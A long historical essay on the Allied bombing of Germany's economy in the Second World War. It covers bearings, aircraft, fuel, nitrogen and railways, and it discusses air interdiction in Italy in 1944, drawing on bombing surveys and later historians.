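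The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) condenses some two hundred detailed studies. The Survey's teams followed the advancing armies into Germany to reach records before anyone destroyed them, and four team members died doing so. The teams inspected several hundred plants and towns, found German documents, and questioned thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving leaders. They could not visit targets in the Soviet zone.

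The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's main economic finding was that Germany was resilient because it had been "undermobilized" for most of the war. Hitler had planned for short campaigns, and in September 1941 he was so sure of beating the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in arms production. Germany made fewer arms than Britain in 1940 and 1941. Much of its industry worked a single shift throughout the war, and the average working week was shorter than in Britain. Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942, tripled output, and the Survey took this as a sign of how much capacity his predecessors had left unused.

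The German economy had several kinds of slack. Civilians consumed a great deal in the early years, and shops and households held large stocks, which helped people in the cities get through the raids. Factories had machinery they did not fully use, so managers could replace a wrecked machine with an idle one. There was enough labour, much of it foreign, to clear rubble and repair damage without much disruption to essential production. Industrialists were also hoarding steel. In ten cities that the Survey examined closely, production fell moderately after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks.

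Ball bearings are the best-known example. About half of Germany's output came from plants around Schweinfurt, which American bombers attacked on 17 August 1943. In September the plants' output was 35% of its level before the raid. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid on 14 October and did not return for four months. The Germans used the time to disperse production, draw on stocks and redesign equipment to take other kinds of bearing. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

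Olson's 1962 article on the bombing offensive explained the result by how the bearings were used. Many were in places where a plain bearing, a simple sleeve with no balls or rollers, would have worked as well. Once manufacturers switched those uses to plain bearings, the remaining supply of ball and roller bearings could cover the much smaller number of machines that needed them. The government meanwhile took labour and capital from other work to rebuild capacity at scattered sites.

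The Schweinfurt raids are evidence only about a partial and temporary cut. If plants elsewhere kept up their output, Germany still had about two-thirds of its normal supply of new bearings in September 1943, plus its stocks. In the threshold model, critical uses would have lost nothing if they needed less than that. Speer later said that bearings had been a bottleneck and that heavier attacks would have done serious harm. He may have been right, but the Americans never kept the plants out of action long enough to test this.

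### Aircraft factories

The attack on aircraft factories did more damage to production, at least at first. Between July and December 1943, the number of Messerschmitt 109 fighters the air force accepted each month fell from 725 to 357. The Survey attributes part of the fall to moving factories into smaller, safer premises and part to bad weather that prevented test flights. In the last week of February 1944 American bombers dropped 3,636 tons on the industry, and within weeks they had hit every known aircraft plant. Yet the air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January, and 39,807 over the whole year, compared with 15,596 in 1942.

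The Survey attributed this to spare capacity. Aircraft firms had more floor space and tools than they needed, and machine tools often survived when the buildings around them were destroyed. A new Fighter Staff, which brought the industry under Speer's ministry, cut the number of aircraft types and used the spare capacity.

Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* that the Fighter Staff cannot have caused most of the increase in aircraft production by July 1944, because it began work only at the end of February and even the simplest fighter took six months to build. The Air Ministry had already obtained more than half a million extra workers and expanded engine production during 1943. The Fighter Staff then gave aircraft first claim on materials, labour, food and transport. Speer told journalists in June 1944 that the industry had recovered so quickly because his ministry had moved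 capacity into it from tank production.

Germany moved resources from one weapon to another. In an interview with Laurence Rees, Tooze said that Speer shuffled resources ruthlessly between priority programmes, so tanks might be favoured one month and something else later. An attacker watching only the favoured programme would overestimate how easily the country was coping. The threshold model treats critical uses as a single block, but a government short of supplies also has to rank its weapons, and Germany protected fighter production partly by giving other weapons less.

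Prisoners bore much of the remaining burden. Workers in aircraft factories had a 72-hour week from the spring of 1944. Favoured employees, most of them German, received extra food and clothing, while Erhard Milch of the Air Ministry proposed hanging prisoners of war who refused to work. By that summer, about 35% of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg factory came from SS subcontractors using concentration camp labour. Flossenbürg was one of the camps that supplied the factory, and at least 20,000 people died there and in its satellite camps. The regime kept up production by working captives to death, whereas Broadberry and Harrison's displacement effect usually describes a regime making its own civilians poorer.

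### Bombed towns and spared towns

National output figures cannot show what German factories would have made without the bombing. To estimate this, the British Bombing Survey Unit, the British government's own smaller investigation, compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped, using monthly figures for each branch of industry from April 1943 to June 1944. Economists now call this method difference-in-differences. Anything that raised output nationally, such as a drive for labour, should have raised it in both groups, so the difference in their growth gives an estimate of the raids' effect on output.

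Output rose in both groups. In the bombed towns, total industrial output fell short of the growth in the spared towns by 13.7%, but war output fell short by only 6%. If the loss had been spread equally across all production, war output would also have fallen short by 13.7%, and with full reallocation it would not have fallen short at all. German industry therefore avoided somewhat more than half of the potential loss to war production. Civilian production must have fallen short by much more. If war industry made up half of output in the bombed towns, a share chosen only for illustration, civilian output fell short by about 21%.

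The gap also narrowed over time. The investigators thought practice had made the Germans "more skilled at diverting the effects of air attack" onto civilian industry. The investigators' estimates for Germany as a whole, which Harrison and Voth reprint, can be used to check this.

| Period | Loss of all industrial output from town raids | Loss of war output | War loss divided by total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
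| 1942 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.71 |
| January–June 1943 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 0.94 |
| July–December 1943 | 10.5% | 6.9% | 0.66 |
| January–June 1944 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.42 |

The smaller losses of early 1944 are weak evidence of skill by themselves, because in the spring the bombers based in England switched to preparing for the invasion of France. The last column is more informative. For each percentage point of output that the raids cost industry as a whole, war industry lost almost a full point in early 1943 and less than half a point a year later. We would expect this decline if managers and officials were learning to shift the losses to other industries.

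War output may also have suffered less because of where the factories stood. The American Survey observed that industrial plants were usually on the outskirts of German cities, while the RAF aimed at built-up areas. If arms factories were further out than bakeries and clothing workshops, they would have lost less output even without reallocation. But location can't easily explain why the ratio fell during 1943 and 1944 unless arms factories were also moving out of the towns. Some were, and that would itself have been a form of adaptation.

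The Allies did not choose the 14 spared towns at random, either. Some firms had been moving east, away from the bombers, so part of the growth in safer towns may have been production that the bombed towns had lost. The comparison would then overstate the loss to Germany as a whole. Harrison and Voth point to an error in the other direction. A raid on one town can deprive factories in another of parts, building materials or repair crews, and the comparison misses damage that lowers output in both groups of towns. Nobody knows which error is larger. The method is better at showing how the loss was divided between war and civilian industry than at measuring the total.

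The American Survey made a higher estimate of the total, calculating that town raids reduced German production by 9% in 1943 and 17% in 1944. It divided the output lost in ten cities by the tonnage of bombs that fell on them, then applied that rate to all town raids. This assumes that every ton did the same damage, regardless of what the Germans had learned in the meantime. Judging by the British figures, they seem to have learned a good deal, so the estimate for 1944 is probably too high. The Survey's estimates also cover all production, with no separate figure for weapons.

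### The pause of 1943

Bombing did hold back German arms production for a time. Speer's chief statistician, Rolf Wagenführ, kept a monthly index of armaments output, with the average for January and February 1942 set at 100. The index climbed to a little over 230 by mid-1943 and stayed there until February 1944, when it began rising again, reaching 330 in July.

To learn whether bombing had caused the pause, the British investigators estimated how much each plant in each branch of war industry could have produced and added up the results. Potential output kept rising while actual output stayed flat. On Harrison and Voth's reading, the shortfall averaged 16 index points between April 1943 and June 1944, or about 5% to 7% of potential. During those months the Allies dropped about 81,000 tons of bombs a quarter on economic targets. They had dropped about 7,000 tons a quarter over the previous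 two years, when there was no shortfall.

Which bombs were responsible is less certain. Harrison's 2023 paper dates the first shortfall to the third quarter of 1943, but Harrison and Voth, using the same British data, put it in the second. A second-quarter shortfall points to the RAF's campaign against the industrial towns of the Ruhr, which ran from March to July. By the third quarter, the RAF had also burned much of Hamburg, and American bombers had begun their daylight raids on factories. The historian Phillips O'Brien stresses the production lost through dispersing factories. German sources put this loss at up to half of the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters between the summer of 1943 and early 1944.

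An estimate of potential output also depends on its assumptions. A plant might have run below capacity because it lacked workers or steel for reasons unrelated to bombing. But the timing of the shortfall fits the large increase in tonnage, and its size is close to the 6% estimated by comparing towns. The two estimates share some weaknesses, since the same unit produced both, and its head, Solly Zuckerman, had argued during the war for bombing railways instead. Together they are still fairly good evidence that bombing reduced arms output by several percent, far less than the planners had hoped for but more than the rising index suggests.

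Arms output is an incomplete measure of the damage, because it includes the many arms Germany had to use against the bombers. More than half of the 93,000 military aircraft it built after 1941 were fighters, and from 1942 it stationed more of them in the west and over Germany than on the eastern front. By 1943 it had more than 55,000 anti-aircraft guns, which used a fifth of all the ammunition it produced. The regime also increased production of furniture and textiles for people who had lost their homes in air raids, because it was afraid to ignore their needs.

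### Was there really a cushion?

The Survey's picture of an easygoing war economy was very influential. Engineering and Science Monthly, a Caltech magazine, called the underuse of German industry one of the "astounding revelations" of the war's end. Nicholas Kaldor, an economist who had worked with Galbraith on the Survey, developed the argument in 1946, and Burton Klein supported it with statistics in a 1959 book. Galbraith held to it for decades. In Outlook India, he called the bombing "gravely disappointing" and recalled that fighter production had risen after the attacks on aircraft plants.

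Klein's figures suggest that German civilians had something to spare. In constant prices, consumer spending fell from 71 billion Reichsmarks in 1939 to 57 billion in 1943, a drop of about 20%, while government spending more than doubled. The British investigators' figures show civilian consumption in 1941 at 90% of its 1939 level in Germany and 81% in Britain. On this view, a government that expected a long war would have cut civilian consumption further and sooner.

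Later historians rejected most of this. Richard Overy argued that Hitler's regime had been preparing for a major war since the 1930s and had committed much of the economy to it early. In Overy's account, output stayed low because firms used resources badly. Under many contracts the state paid a firm's costs plus a percentage, so a firm that cut its costs also cut its profit.

Speer's statistics also made the increase after 1942 look more sudden than it was. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) report in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* that his office started the index in two months of unusually low output, which hid the substantial growth between 1938 and 1940. They also report that it counted weapons made in occupied countries and counted repaired aircraft as new. Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised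 the series and found no break in 1942, when Speer took over.

Budraß and his co-authors also examined the annual audits of seven aircraft firms that together represented about half of the industry. The government had introduced fixed-price contracts in the industry in 1937 and ordered firms to concentrate on a few types of aircraft in 1938. Productivity rose mostly before 1942, as workers became practised at building the same aircraft. Output kept growing after that largely because the firms had more workers and equipment. Budraß and his colleagues acknowledge that these firms may not be typical, but aircraft made up about 40% of armaments production.

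Klein's investment figures were too low as well. He put all gross domestic investment from 1941 to 1943 at 19 billion Reichsmarks, but Scherner later found that investment in industrial plant and equipment alone was slightly higher than that. Civilians were also less comfortable than the Survey believed. Harrison and Voth report that the rations of a worker's family fell from 2,435 calories per person a day in 1939–40 to 1,928 in 1941–42, before heavy bombing began.

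If the later historians are right, German output would have risen anyway, because factories that the regime began building early in the war were coming into use. Its growth under the bombing is then not evidence that the economy had been running well below capacity, and bombing could have prevented a good deal of production without making the index fall. Speer's record also would not show how much slack an ordinary industrial country has, although the Survey's readers often used it that way.

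The evidence for reallocation holds up better. The British comparison is between two groups of towns, so exaggerations in Speer's national index barely affect it. Its finding that civilian industry took most of the loss requires only that Germany was still making some things it could do without. Olson's explanation of Schweinfurt depends on how German engineers used bearings, and even a fully mobilized economy can use expensive bearings where cheap ones would do.

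The spare machinery was also real and protected production from bombing, but it was probably a result of early mobilisation. A country that invests heavily in arms factories and then drafts millions of men will have more machines than it can staff, and many of its plants will run only one shift. If that explains Germany's idle machines, the Survey mistook them for evidence of late mobilisation.

Germany also took part of its cushion from other countries. In 1942 and 1943 its net imports, most of them extracted from occupied Europe, equalled about 15% of its national product. By 1944 one in five civilian workers in industry, transport and agriculture was a foreigner. This helps explain how a heavily mobilised country could keep absorbing losses, but the cushion would shrink as the German army retreated.

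When an economy is heavily mobilised, critical uses take a larger share of its resources, so it has less to give up. This fits the period from the spring of 1943 better than the Survey's account does, because a country with ample slack should have been able to keep its arms output at full potential. For most of the war, civilian consumption held up better in Germany than in Britain. In 1944, when the Allies had only just begun their sustained attacks on oil plants and railways, German consumption fell to 73% of its 1939 level, compared with 77% in Britain.

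## German fuel, nitrogen and railways in 1944 and 1945

German industry had adapted to two years of heavy bombing, but it adapted much less well once the Allies turned to oil plants and railways. The first large raids on the oil plants came in May 1944. Germany surrendered a year later, after months in which aircraft stood without fuel, gunners fired shells partly filled with rock salt and locomotives ran out of coal. The bombing reduced supplies of aviation fuel, nitrogen and rail transport, which differed greatly in how much use Germany could give up. Almost no civilian use of aviation fuel was left to cut, while more than half of the country's nitrogen went to farms as fertiliser. Railways carried all the other inputs, so damage to them made reallocation harder.

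### Fuel

Before the war Germany built plants to make liquid fuel from coal, so that a naval blockade could not cut off its oil. By 1944 nearly all its aviation fuel came from 13 of these synthetic fuel plants, which concentrated the supply at a few large sites within reach of bombers.

Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, wanted to attack Germany's oil plants in the spring of 1944. General Eisenhower, who was preparing to invade France, preferred to bomb railways. According to *The Combined Bomber Offensive's Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry* (Parramore, 2012), Spaatz won permission for two days of raids by arguing that German fighters would have to defend the plants and that American escorts could then shoot them down. The bombers attacked five plants on 12 May and seven on 28 May. The sustained campaign began in June, after the Normandy landings.

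The synthetic plants had been producing 316,000 tons of fuel a month. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that they produced 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. Production of other fuels fell less. According to Parramore's figures for all sources, production of aviation gasoline fell by 94% between March 1944 and January 1945, while motor gasoline fell by 63% and diesel by 36%.

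In the threshold model, the size of this cut mattered even more than the lack of civilian uses. Without stocks, if combat flying had needed 90% of April's supply, it would have been 81% short of fuel in July and 97% short in September. If it had needed only 40%, it would still have been 57% short in July and 93% short in September. At Schweinfurt the Americans had briefly removed about a third of Germany's new bearings, which a country could absorb by giving things up, but it could not absorb the loss of nearly all its aviation fuel that way.

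Fuel stocks delayed the shortage. According to *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*, Germany produced more aviation fuel than it used for the first time in September 1943, and its stocks were larger than ever when the oil raids began. The air force had made the critical saving by cutting pilot training, which was itself an important loss. From May 1944 Germany used more oil than it produced, and within six months it had practically exhausted its stocks.

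On 5 June the air force issued an order ranking its uses of fuel. British codebreakers read it and passed it on the next day, and Williamson Murray's *Strategy for Defeat* (1983) prints the decrypted text. Only the bomber, fighter and ground-attack commands and the director general of supply would receive fuel in June. Even so, the air force had to start using the armed forces' central reserve, and it told units to economise strictly on transport, personal and communications flights. On 10 July it stopped training bomber crews except to replace losses. In August factories began running in new aircraft engines for half an hour instead of two hours. That month the air fleet on the French border flew only fighter defence missions, and fighter pilots in Greece took off only if they expected combat.

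Pilot training was easy to cut because closing a flying school does not weaken a squadron until the school's next pupils fail to arrive. By the middle of the summer, schools were shutting down for lack of fuel. By the end of the war, the air force was sending pilots into combat with 40 to 45 hours of flying. Badly trained pilots lost more aircraft and gave the oil plants less protection, and the air force had to rush their replacements through even shorter courses. Fuel diverted from the schools kept squadrons flying in the summer, but the lost training left them increasingly less able to fight well in the autumn and winter.

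New German pilots had perhaps 110 flying hours, compared with 360 for Americans, a gap that Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes to the fuel shortage. Combat losses had already shortened the courses before the first oil raid, and the lack of fuel then made it impossible to lengthen them again. Germany began 1944 with 2,395 pilots in its front-line single-engine fighter units and lost 2,262 in the next five months. In April alone the fighter force lost 489 pilots, and the schools sent only 396 new ones. The schools had also released more than 80 instructors to fill empty cockpits.

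Meanwhile, Germany was building more fighters than ever. The air force accepted 3,375 in September, the month in which the synthetic plants produced 5,000 tons of aviation gasoline. Only a minority of these aircraft seem to have fought. The Survey could not establish what happened to the rest, and thought that inflated statistics might have included some that never existed. An air force needs aircraft, pilots and fuel in fairly fixed proportions, so switching factories from tanks to fighters did little good once fuel and pilots were scarcer than aircraft. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had said in early 1943 that he would rather have aircraft idle for lack of petrol than have none.

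### The repair of Leuna

The Germans repaired the oil plants much faster than the Allies expected. Leuna, the largest, stopped production after the raid of 12 May but was partly working again in about ten days. The Americans hit it again on 28 May, and by early July it had recovered to about 75% of capacity. Raids on 7 and 20 July each stopped it for two or three days. Further attacks at the end of July and in August, September and early October kept it closed until the middle of October.

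According to the damage log in *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), the first raid alone broke steam lines in more than 100 places, water lines in more than 50 and power cables in about 100. Bombs rarely wrecked the heavy compressors, which stood behind concrete walls, and Leuna had several of most machines. The raids stopped production by destroying "man-hours rather than equipment". Edmund Geilenberg, whom Speer put in charge of repairs, had 150,000 people working on the oil plants by September and 350,000 by late autumn. He took some of the skilled workers from tank and locomotive factories.

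Ball-bearing plants had recovered in the same way, but the Americans had gone four months without attacking Schweinfurt. They attacked Leuna 20 times, and the RAF twice. Only about 10% of the bombs landed inside the plant, yet its output from the first raid to the end of the war averaged 9% of capacity. Speer had told Hitler after the first raids that Germany's only hope was that the enemy would not persist. The record at Leuna is hard to reconcile with Harrison's statement that the repeated bombing that might have prevented such recoveries "was not undertaken". Production recovered a little in October and November, mainly because cloud forced the Americans to aim by radar.

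Some historians, including Robert Pape and John Mosier, attribute the fuel shortage to the loss of foreign oil fields to the Soviet army. Parramore, a retired US Air Force officer, replies that bombing had already stopped the Romanian refineries at Ploesti before Soviet troops arrived in August 1944, and that Germany kept the Hungarian fields until April 1945. The Survey found only that bombing and the mining of the Danube had substantially reduced Romanian deliveries before the Soviet occupation ended them. This dispute matters for motor fuel and diesel, but much less for aviation fuel, which Germany made at home. A month before the Soviet army reached Ploesti, the synthetic plants' output of aviation fuel had already fallen by 83%.

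The army ran short later than the air force. It attacked in the Ardennes on 16 December without enough fuel for the operation, counting on capturing Allied dumps. It failed to capture them, and many tank units were lost when they ran out of fuel. In February and March 1945 the Germans gathered 1,200 tanks at the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks had no gasoline and the Soviets overran them. By then any motor trip of more than 60 miles required a general's approval, and oxen were pulling armoured vehicles to the front.

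### Nitrogen

The Allies damaged Germany's nitrogen supply largely by accident. The plants that made synthetic ammonia, the source of Germany's nitrogen, used the same coal, gases and high-pressure equipment as synthetic fuel plants, and often stood on the same site. Bombs meant for the fuel plants therefore cut nitrogen output from about 75,000 tons a month in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year.

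As in the First World War, farms and explosives factories competed for this nitrogen. Farms received 54% of the supply for the 1943–44 crop year. Officials first planned to give them 25% for 1944–45 but later decided to give them none. If the first plan was meant to keep all other users fully supplied, officials must have expected total output to fall by about 39%. Their method was roughly right, but they badly underestimated the attack.

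These cuts protected munitions until about the end of 1944. The threshold model gives a similar result. Farms took 54% of supply and other users needed about 34,500 tons a month, so cutting farms first could keep the others fully supplied until output fell by more than 54%. At 20,000 tons a month, the others were 42% short even though farms received nothing. Some of them did not make explosives, so the government could have protected explosives for somewhat longer by cutting those users' supply too.

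The Survey reports that the supply of explosives declined once the farm allocation was gone. Factories filled shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt. Anti-aircraft crews received orders to fire only at planes attacking the installation they guarded, and only when sure of a hit. By the end of the war every front was short of ammunition.

The nitrogen shortage was not the only cause of the decline in ammunition output. The same raids cut the supply of methanol, which Germany needed to make TNT and a more powerful explosive called hexogen, and Germany eventually stopped making hexogen. According to *The Wages of Destruction*, ammunition output peaked in September. This was before the nitrogen cushion was exhausted, so something else must have caused the first part of the decline. The methanol shortage and transport problems are both plausible causes.

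Taking fertiliser from farms did less harm to the war effort than it had in 1915 and 1916, because the fighting stopped before the poor harvest came in. A few weeks before the surrender, Speer, who had decided that the war was lost, moved nitrogen from ammunition back to agriculture. His aim was now to protect the next crop, which made fertiliser the critical use.

### Railways

Germany started the war with an excellent railway system that had more lines and yards than it needed. Canals and rivers carried between 21% and 26% of freight, and commercial road transport less than 3%, so the country had no good replacement for its trains. The raids before September 1944 did not seriously reduce the traffic the railways could handle. In September and October the Allies bombed marshalling yards, bridges, lines and moving trains on a much larger scale.

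| Week | Freight cars loaded in Germany |
|---|---|
| Ending 19 August 1944 | about 900,000 |
| Last week of October 1944 | 700,000 |
| Ending 23 December 1944 | 550,000 |
| Ending 3 March 1945 | 214,000 |

Bombing closed the two main canals out of the Ruhr, Germany's chief coal and steel district, on 23 September. On 14 October a bomb set off a demolition charge that the Germans had placed on a bridge at Cologne, and the wreckage blocked the Rhine. Coal could no longer reach southern Germany by water.

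The government gave military traffic priority but had much less control over which civilian traffic stopped. Goods that filled less than a whole train had to pass through marshalling yards, where workers sorted cars by destination. When bombs wrecked the yards, these shipments were disrupted first, and they included weapons parts as well as consumer goods. Reallocating supplies means sending them to different places, which the railways did through these yards.

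Coal made up about 40% of rail traffic. At the beginning of 1944 the railway division that served most of the Ruhr supplied 21,400 cars a day for coal. The September raids cut that to 12,000, and by January 1945 it was 9,000. The railways began seizing coal from their own cargoes to fuel locomotives, but their stocks still fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. By March some locomotives in the south stood idle because there were no trains to bring them coal.

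Total output held up through November and then fell sharply in almost every industry. The British Bombing Survey Unit tried to show that the loss of the railways had caused this fall. According to Harrison, its investigators first compared 31 railway districts month by month through 1944. Shipments fell steeply from August in the 23 districts that the Allies had bombed, but did not decline in the other eight. This is good evidence that bombing, rather than some national shortage, reduced shipments. The bombed districts were probably closer to the western front, where the fighting could also have disrupted traffic, but the investigators found that lost territory had little effect on war production before 1945.

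The evidence for the second step, that fewer rail shipments reduced weapons production, is much weaker. War production seemed to fall one or two months after railway shipments did, but the comparison has only ten data points, one for each of the last ten months of the war. Fuel, steel and territory were also shrinking in those months, so almost any two of these series would appear to move together.

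The timing does not fit perfectly, either. Arms output began to fall after July, and railway shipments began to fall in August. If lost shipments took a month or more to reduce arms output, they cannot have caused the first part of the decline. *The Wages of Destruction* also reports that Speer padded July's total in a speech to Nazi party leaders by adding the output he expected in the first week of August. If the armaments index contains the same padding, it exaggerates both the July peak and the drop that followed. The records of coal deliveries and locomotive fuel are better evidence for the second step than the lag is, because they show how a factory that was not near any bombing could have lost its power and materials.

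Allied planners may have overestimated German adaptability in the case of electricity. They did not target power stations, partly because they believed the grid could make up losses in one region with power from another. The Survey concluded that it could not, and found minutes in which German officials worried that the Allies would discover how vulnerable the system was. It estimated that destroying 45 large plants would have removed almost 40% of the country's generating capacity. The Allies never tried this, so nobody knows how well German industry would have coped.

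### Oil or railways?

The American and British investigators disagreed mainly about the lessons of the fuel shortage. The Americans thought the Allies should have bombed the oil industry sooner and more often. The British thought the attack on the railways had done more to end fuel supplies, because it cut plants off from their materials and kept existing stocks from reaching users. The Americans' own summary calls the transport campaign "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy", although people often describe the disagreement as one over whether attacks on oil or rail defeated that economy.

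The Americans have the better case for aviation fuel in the summer of 1944. The synthetic plants' output of aviation fuel had fallen by 97% by September, when the heavy attacks on German railways were only beginning. Most of the fall in total production of refined fuels also came early. Production was 281,000 tons in September, about a third of the April level, and was slightly higher in December despite the damage to the railways.

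The British argument is stronger for the Ruhr that winter. Parramore finds that all the plants there using one of the two main synthetic processes stopped production at the same time as the attacks on transport. Of five western plants using the other process, two had stopped before those attacks began and one kept working until January 1945. Most of these plants stood beside coal mines, so they should not have needed trains to bring them coal, but they might have had nowhere to store or send the fuel they made. Surviving records do not show how much of the stoppage was due to bombs on the plants and how much to lost transport. The British view also explains how units could run out of fuel while there was still some elsewhere.

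Both groups had reasons to favour their own side. Zuckerman, the British unit's scientific director, had argued for bombing railways during the war, and Spaatz had staked a good deal on oil. Harrison observes that institutional interests could distort the analysis even after the war. By his figures, transport eventually took more than a third of the Allied bombing effort and oil a little over a tenth, so oil seems to have given a large military return for each ton of bombs. But the two campaigns competed for bombers less than these shares suggest. Under an agreement of October 1944, the Americans attacked oil plants on clear days and, when cloud left little chance of hitting them, used radar to bomb railway yards. *Strategy for Defeat* treats the two plans as entirely complementary, and the winter's evidence supports that.

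### Slow, then sudden

Harrison measures how long economic warfare took by asking when each campaign reached a given share of its eventual total.

| Campaign | Months to the first 10% | Months to 50% | Length of the war in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping losses to Germany, First World War | 14 | 33 | 52 |
| Shipping losses to Germany, Second World War | 10 | 31 | 68 |
| Allied bombs on the German economy | 47 | 60 | 68 |

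The Allies took 47 of the war's 68 months to drop the first 10% of the bombs they aimed at the German economy, and half of the bombs fell in the last eight months. Germany, by contrast, inflicted the first 10% of shipping losses in 10 months.

These figures measure ships and bombs, not damage to the enemy's ability to fight. The bombing looks especially slow because it was heaviest at the end, so the bombs dropped earlier are a small share of the total. Most of the delay came from building bombers, training crews and finding fighters that could escort them, rather than from German adaptation. Once the Allies could attack oil in strength, aviation fuel output collapsed in about four months, and stocks lasted about two more.

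Nitrogen shows how a steady attack can have a sudden effect. Suppose bombing had reduced output by the same amount every month, from 75,000 tons at the beginning of May to 20,000 at the end of December, and farms had given up their share first. Munitions and other industrial users would have lost nothing for almost six months, then 42% of their supply in the last two.

Durable products can delay the effects of a lost supply even longer. By the end of 1944 synthetic rubber output had fallen to about a sixth of its wartime peak, because several rubber plants depended on gases from the damaged oil plants. Yet the Survey found no sign of an army rubber shortage before the war ended, perhaps because tyres already in use could last for months. A similar percentage cut in aviation fuel affected the air force during the summer of 1944, because aircraft use up fuel as they fly.

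Harrison attributes the final collapse to Germany having run out of inventories and ways to economise after five years of war. That fits fuel and nitrogen, but not steel. Steel production fell by 61% between July and December 1944, with lost territory accounting for about a third of the drop, yet some German industries still held stocks at the end of the war that the Survey describes as ranging from "comfortable to generous". These stocks were in the wrong places, and the trains could not move them. On 15 March 1945 Speer told Hitler that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks, and Germany surrendered in the eighth week.

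## Armies with small supply needs in Italy, Korea and Vietnam

In the last winter of the Second World War, Germany had steel that its trains could not carry to the factories. Armies also depend on transport, so air forces attack the roads, railways and bridges that bring supplies and troops to the front, a practice called interdiction. American airmen tried it with the British in Italy in 1944, and alone in Korea in 1951 and in Laos and Vietnam up to 1972. The armies they attacked needed few supplies relative to either their size or the capacity of their routes, so these campaigns are a good test of whether an adversary with small needs is hard to starve of supplies.

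### Need and capacity

If an army needs only 5% of what its supply route can carry, an attacker can destroy 90% of the route's capacity without causing a shortage. The army runs short only if the attacker destroys more than 95% and keeps it destroyed. If repair crews can reopen the whole route one day in twenty, the army can bring up everything it needs that day and live on its stocks in between. Spare capacity protects the army in the same way that low-priority uses protect an economy in the threshold model.

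An army may realistically need only 5% of a supply route's capacity. Higgins (1970) compared supply needs with road capacity in *Military Movements and Supply Lines as Comparative Interdiction Targets*, written for RAND, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. An American armoured division attacking in Europe in the Second World War used about 650 tons of supplies a day, a rate that few other armies could match. This was 5.5% of the 11,760 tons that a two-lane paved road could carry if it was open to supply trucks for 20 hours a day, and 13% of the 4,960 tons that a gravel road could carry.

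### Operation Strangle

In the spring of 1944 one German army held the Gustav Line across Italy south of Rome, and another surrounded an Allied beachhead at Anzio. Allied troops had failed to break through at Cassino, and their commanders hoped that an air campaign, later known as Operation Strangle, could dislodge the Germans by cutting off their supplies. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the campaign's directive of 19 March called for reducing the flow of supplies until it was "impracticable" for the Germans to maintain their forces in central Italy. General Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, the supreme commander in the Mediterranean, thought they might have to retreat about as far as Pisa and Rimini by the end of April.

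The Allies overestimated how much the Germans needed. They probably planned on 4,500 tons a day for the two armies. Mark (1994), in *Aerial Interdiction*, an official US Air Force history that draws on German supply records, puts the true requirement at about 2,850 tons, including some for stockpiling. Allied analysts first estimated that this traffic took up 5% of the railways' capacity, and later 10% to 15%. Spence, in *Did Allied Air Interdiction Live up to Expectations in the Italian Campaign*, cites German records in support of the lower figure, at least for an army that was standing still.

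One bombing plan had already failed because of this slack. Solly Zuckerman, who later directed the British survey of the bombing, had advised the Allied air forces in the Mediterranean to attack marshalling yards, where they could destroy locomotives, wagons and repair shops together. In 19 weeks the bombers dropped 8,258 tons on 47 yards without seriously weakening German supply. The front needed only about 15 trains a day, and the Germans assembled them north of the Alps. Allied intelligence officers thought the Germans had enough locomotives to discard each one after a single trip.

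The new plan was to cut every railway line at its bridges and viaducts, about 100 miles or more behind the front. Trucks would then have to cover the remaining distance, and the Allies calculated that Germany did not have enough of them. By one count, Allied aircraft flew 21,688 sorties against German communications between 15 March and 10 May and dropped 25,375 tons of bombs. By mid-May the railways had 75 cuts on an average day. Supply trains for the front had to unload at Florence, about 125 miles north of Rome, except when engineers could reopen a line for a few hours or nights. In the seven weeks to 25 March, 537 wagonloads reached the right stations in the German Tenth Army's area, but only 48 did in the next month.

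The Germans did not retreat. Their fronts were unusually quiet that spring, so the troops used little ammunition, and commanders rationed it strictly. The Tenth Army saved fuel by curtailing "every kind of movement". It prioritized fuel and ammunition on its trucks and let its reserves of food and fodder fall, although its infantry relied on horses. Small ships carried supplies along the coast, and in late April the Germans took trucks with a total capacity of 2,000 tons from construction projects in northern Italy to carry ammunition.

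### The shortage of trucks

Once the bombers had cut the railways, the Germans could no longer rely on the rail network's large capacity, and the number of trucks limited how much they could deliver. The amount trucks can deliver each day equals their total carrying capacity divided by the number of days in a round trip. Forcing the trains to stop farther from the front lengthened the trip. Allied fighter-bombers lengthened it further by attacking vehicles on the roads, which led the Germans to order their convoys to move only at night from early April. The table shows how the longer trips affected the Fourteenth Army, which faced the Anzio beachhead, using the truck capacities that Mark found in its records (2,226 tons in April and 2,330 in May).

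| Date and driving hours | Days in a round trip | Possible deliveries (tons a day) | Divisions' need (tons a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April, day and night | 2 | 1,113 | 980 |
| 15 April, night only | 4 | 557 | 980 |
| 8 May, day and night | 3 | 777 | 940 |
| 8 May, night only | 6 | 388 | 940 |

In April the German Fourteenth Army could have supplied itself if its trucks had been able to drive by day. By May the trucks had so far to travel that the army would have been short of supplies even with daytime driving, and driving only at night halved what they could deliver. The army group above it had withdrawn most of its own trucks from supplying the Fourteenth Army, partly to help the Tenth Army and partly to feed the people of Rome. Feeding Rome took more than half of the army group's transport, so in an emergency the Germans could still have diverted many trucks to the army, though the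 city would have suffered terribly.

The Fourteenth Army also reserved some trucks for moving troops. On 15 April it would have needed nearly all of them to close the gap, and by 8 May they would not have been enough. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in Italy, insisted that the mobile divisions in reserve keep enough vehicles to move at short notice. But the army's supply staff reported in early May that constant use and a lack of tyres were wearing the trucks out, and doubted that the armoured divisions could still move within four hours.

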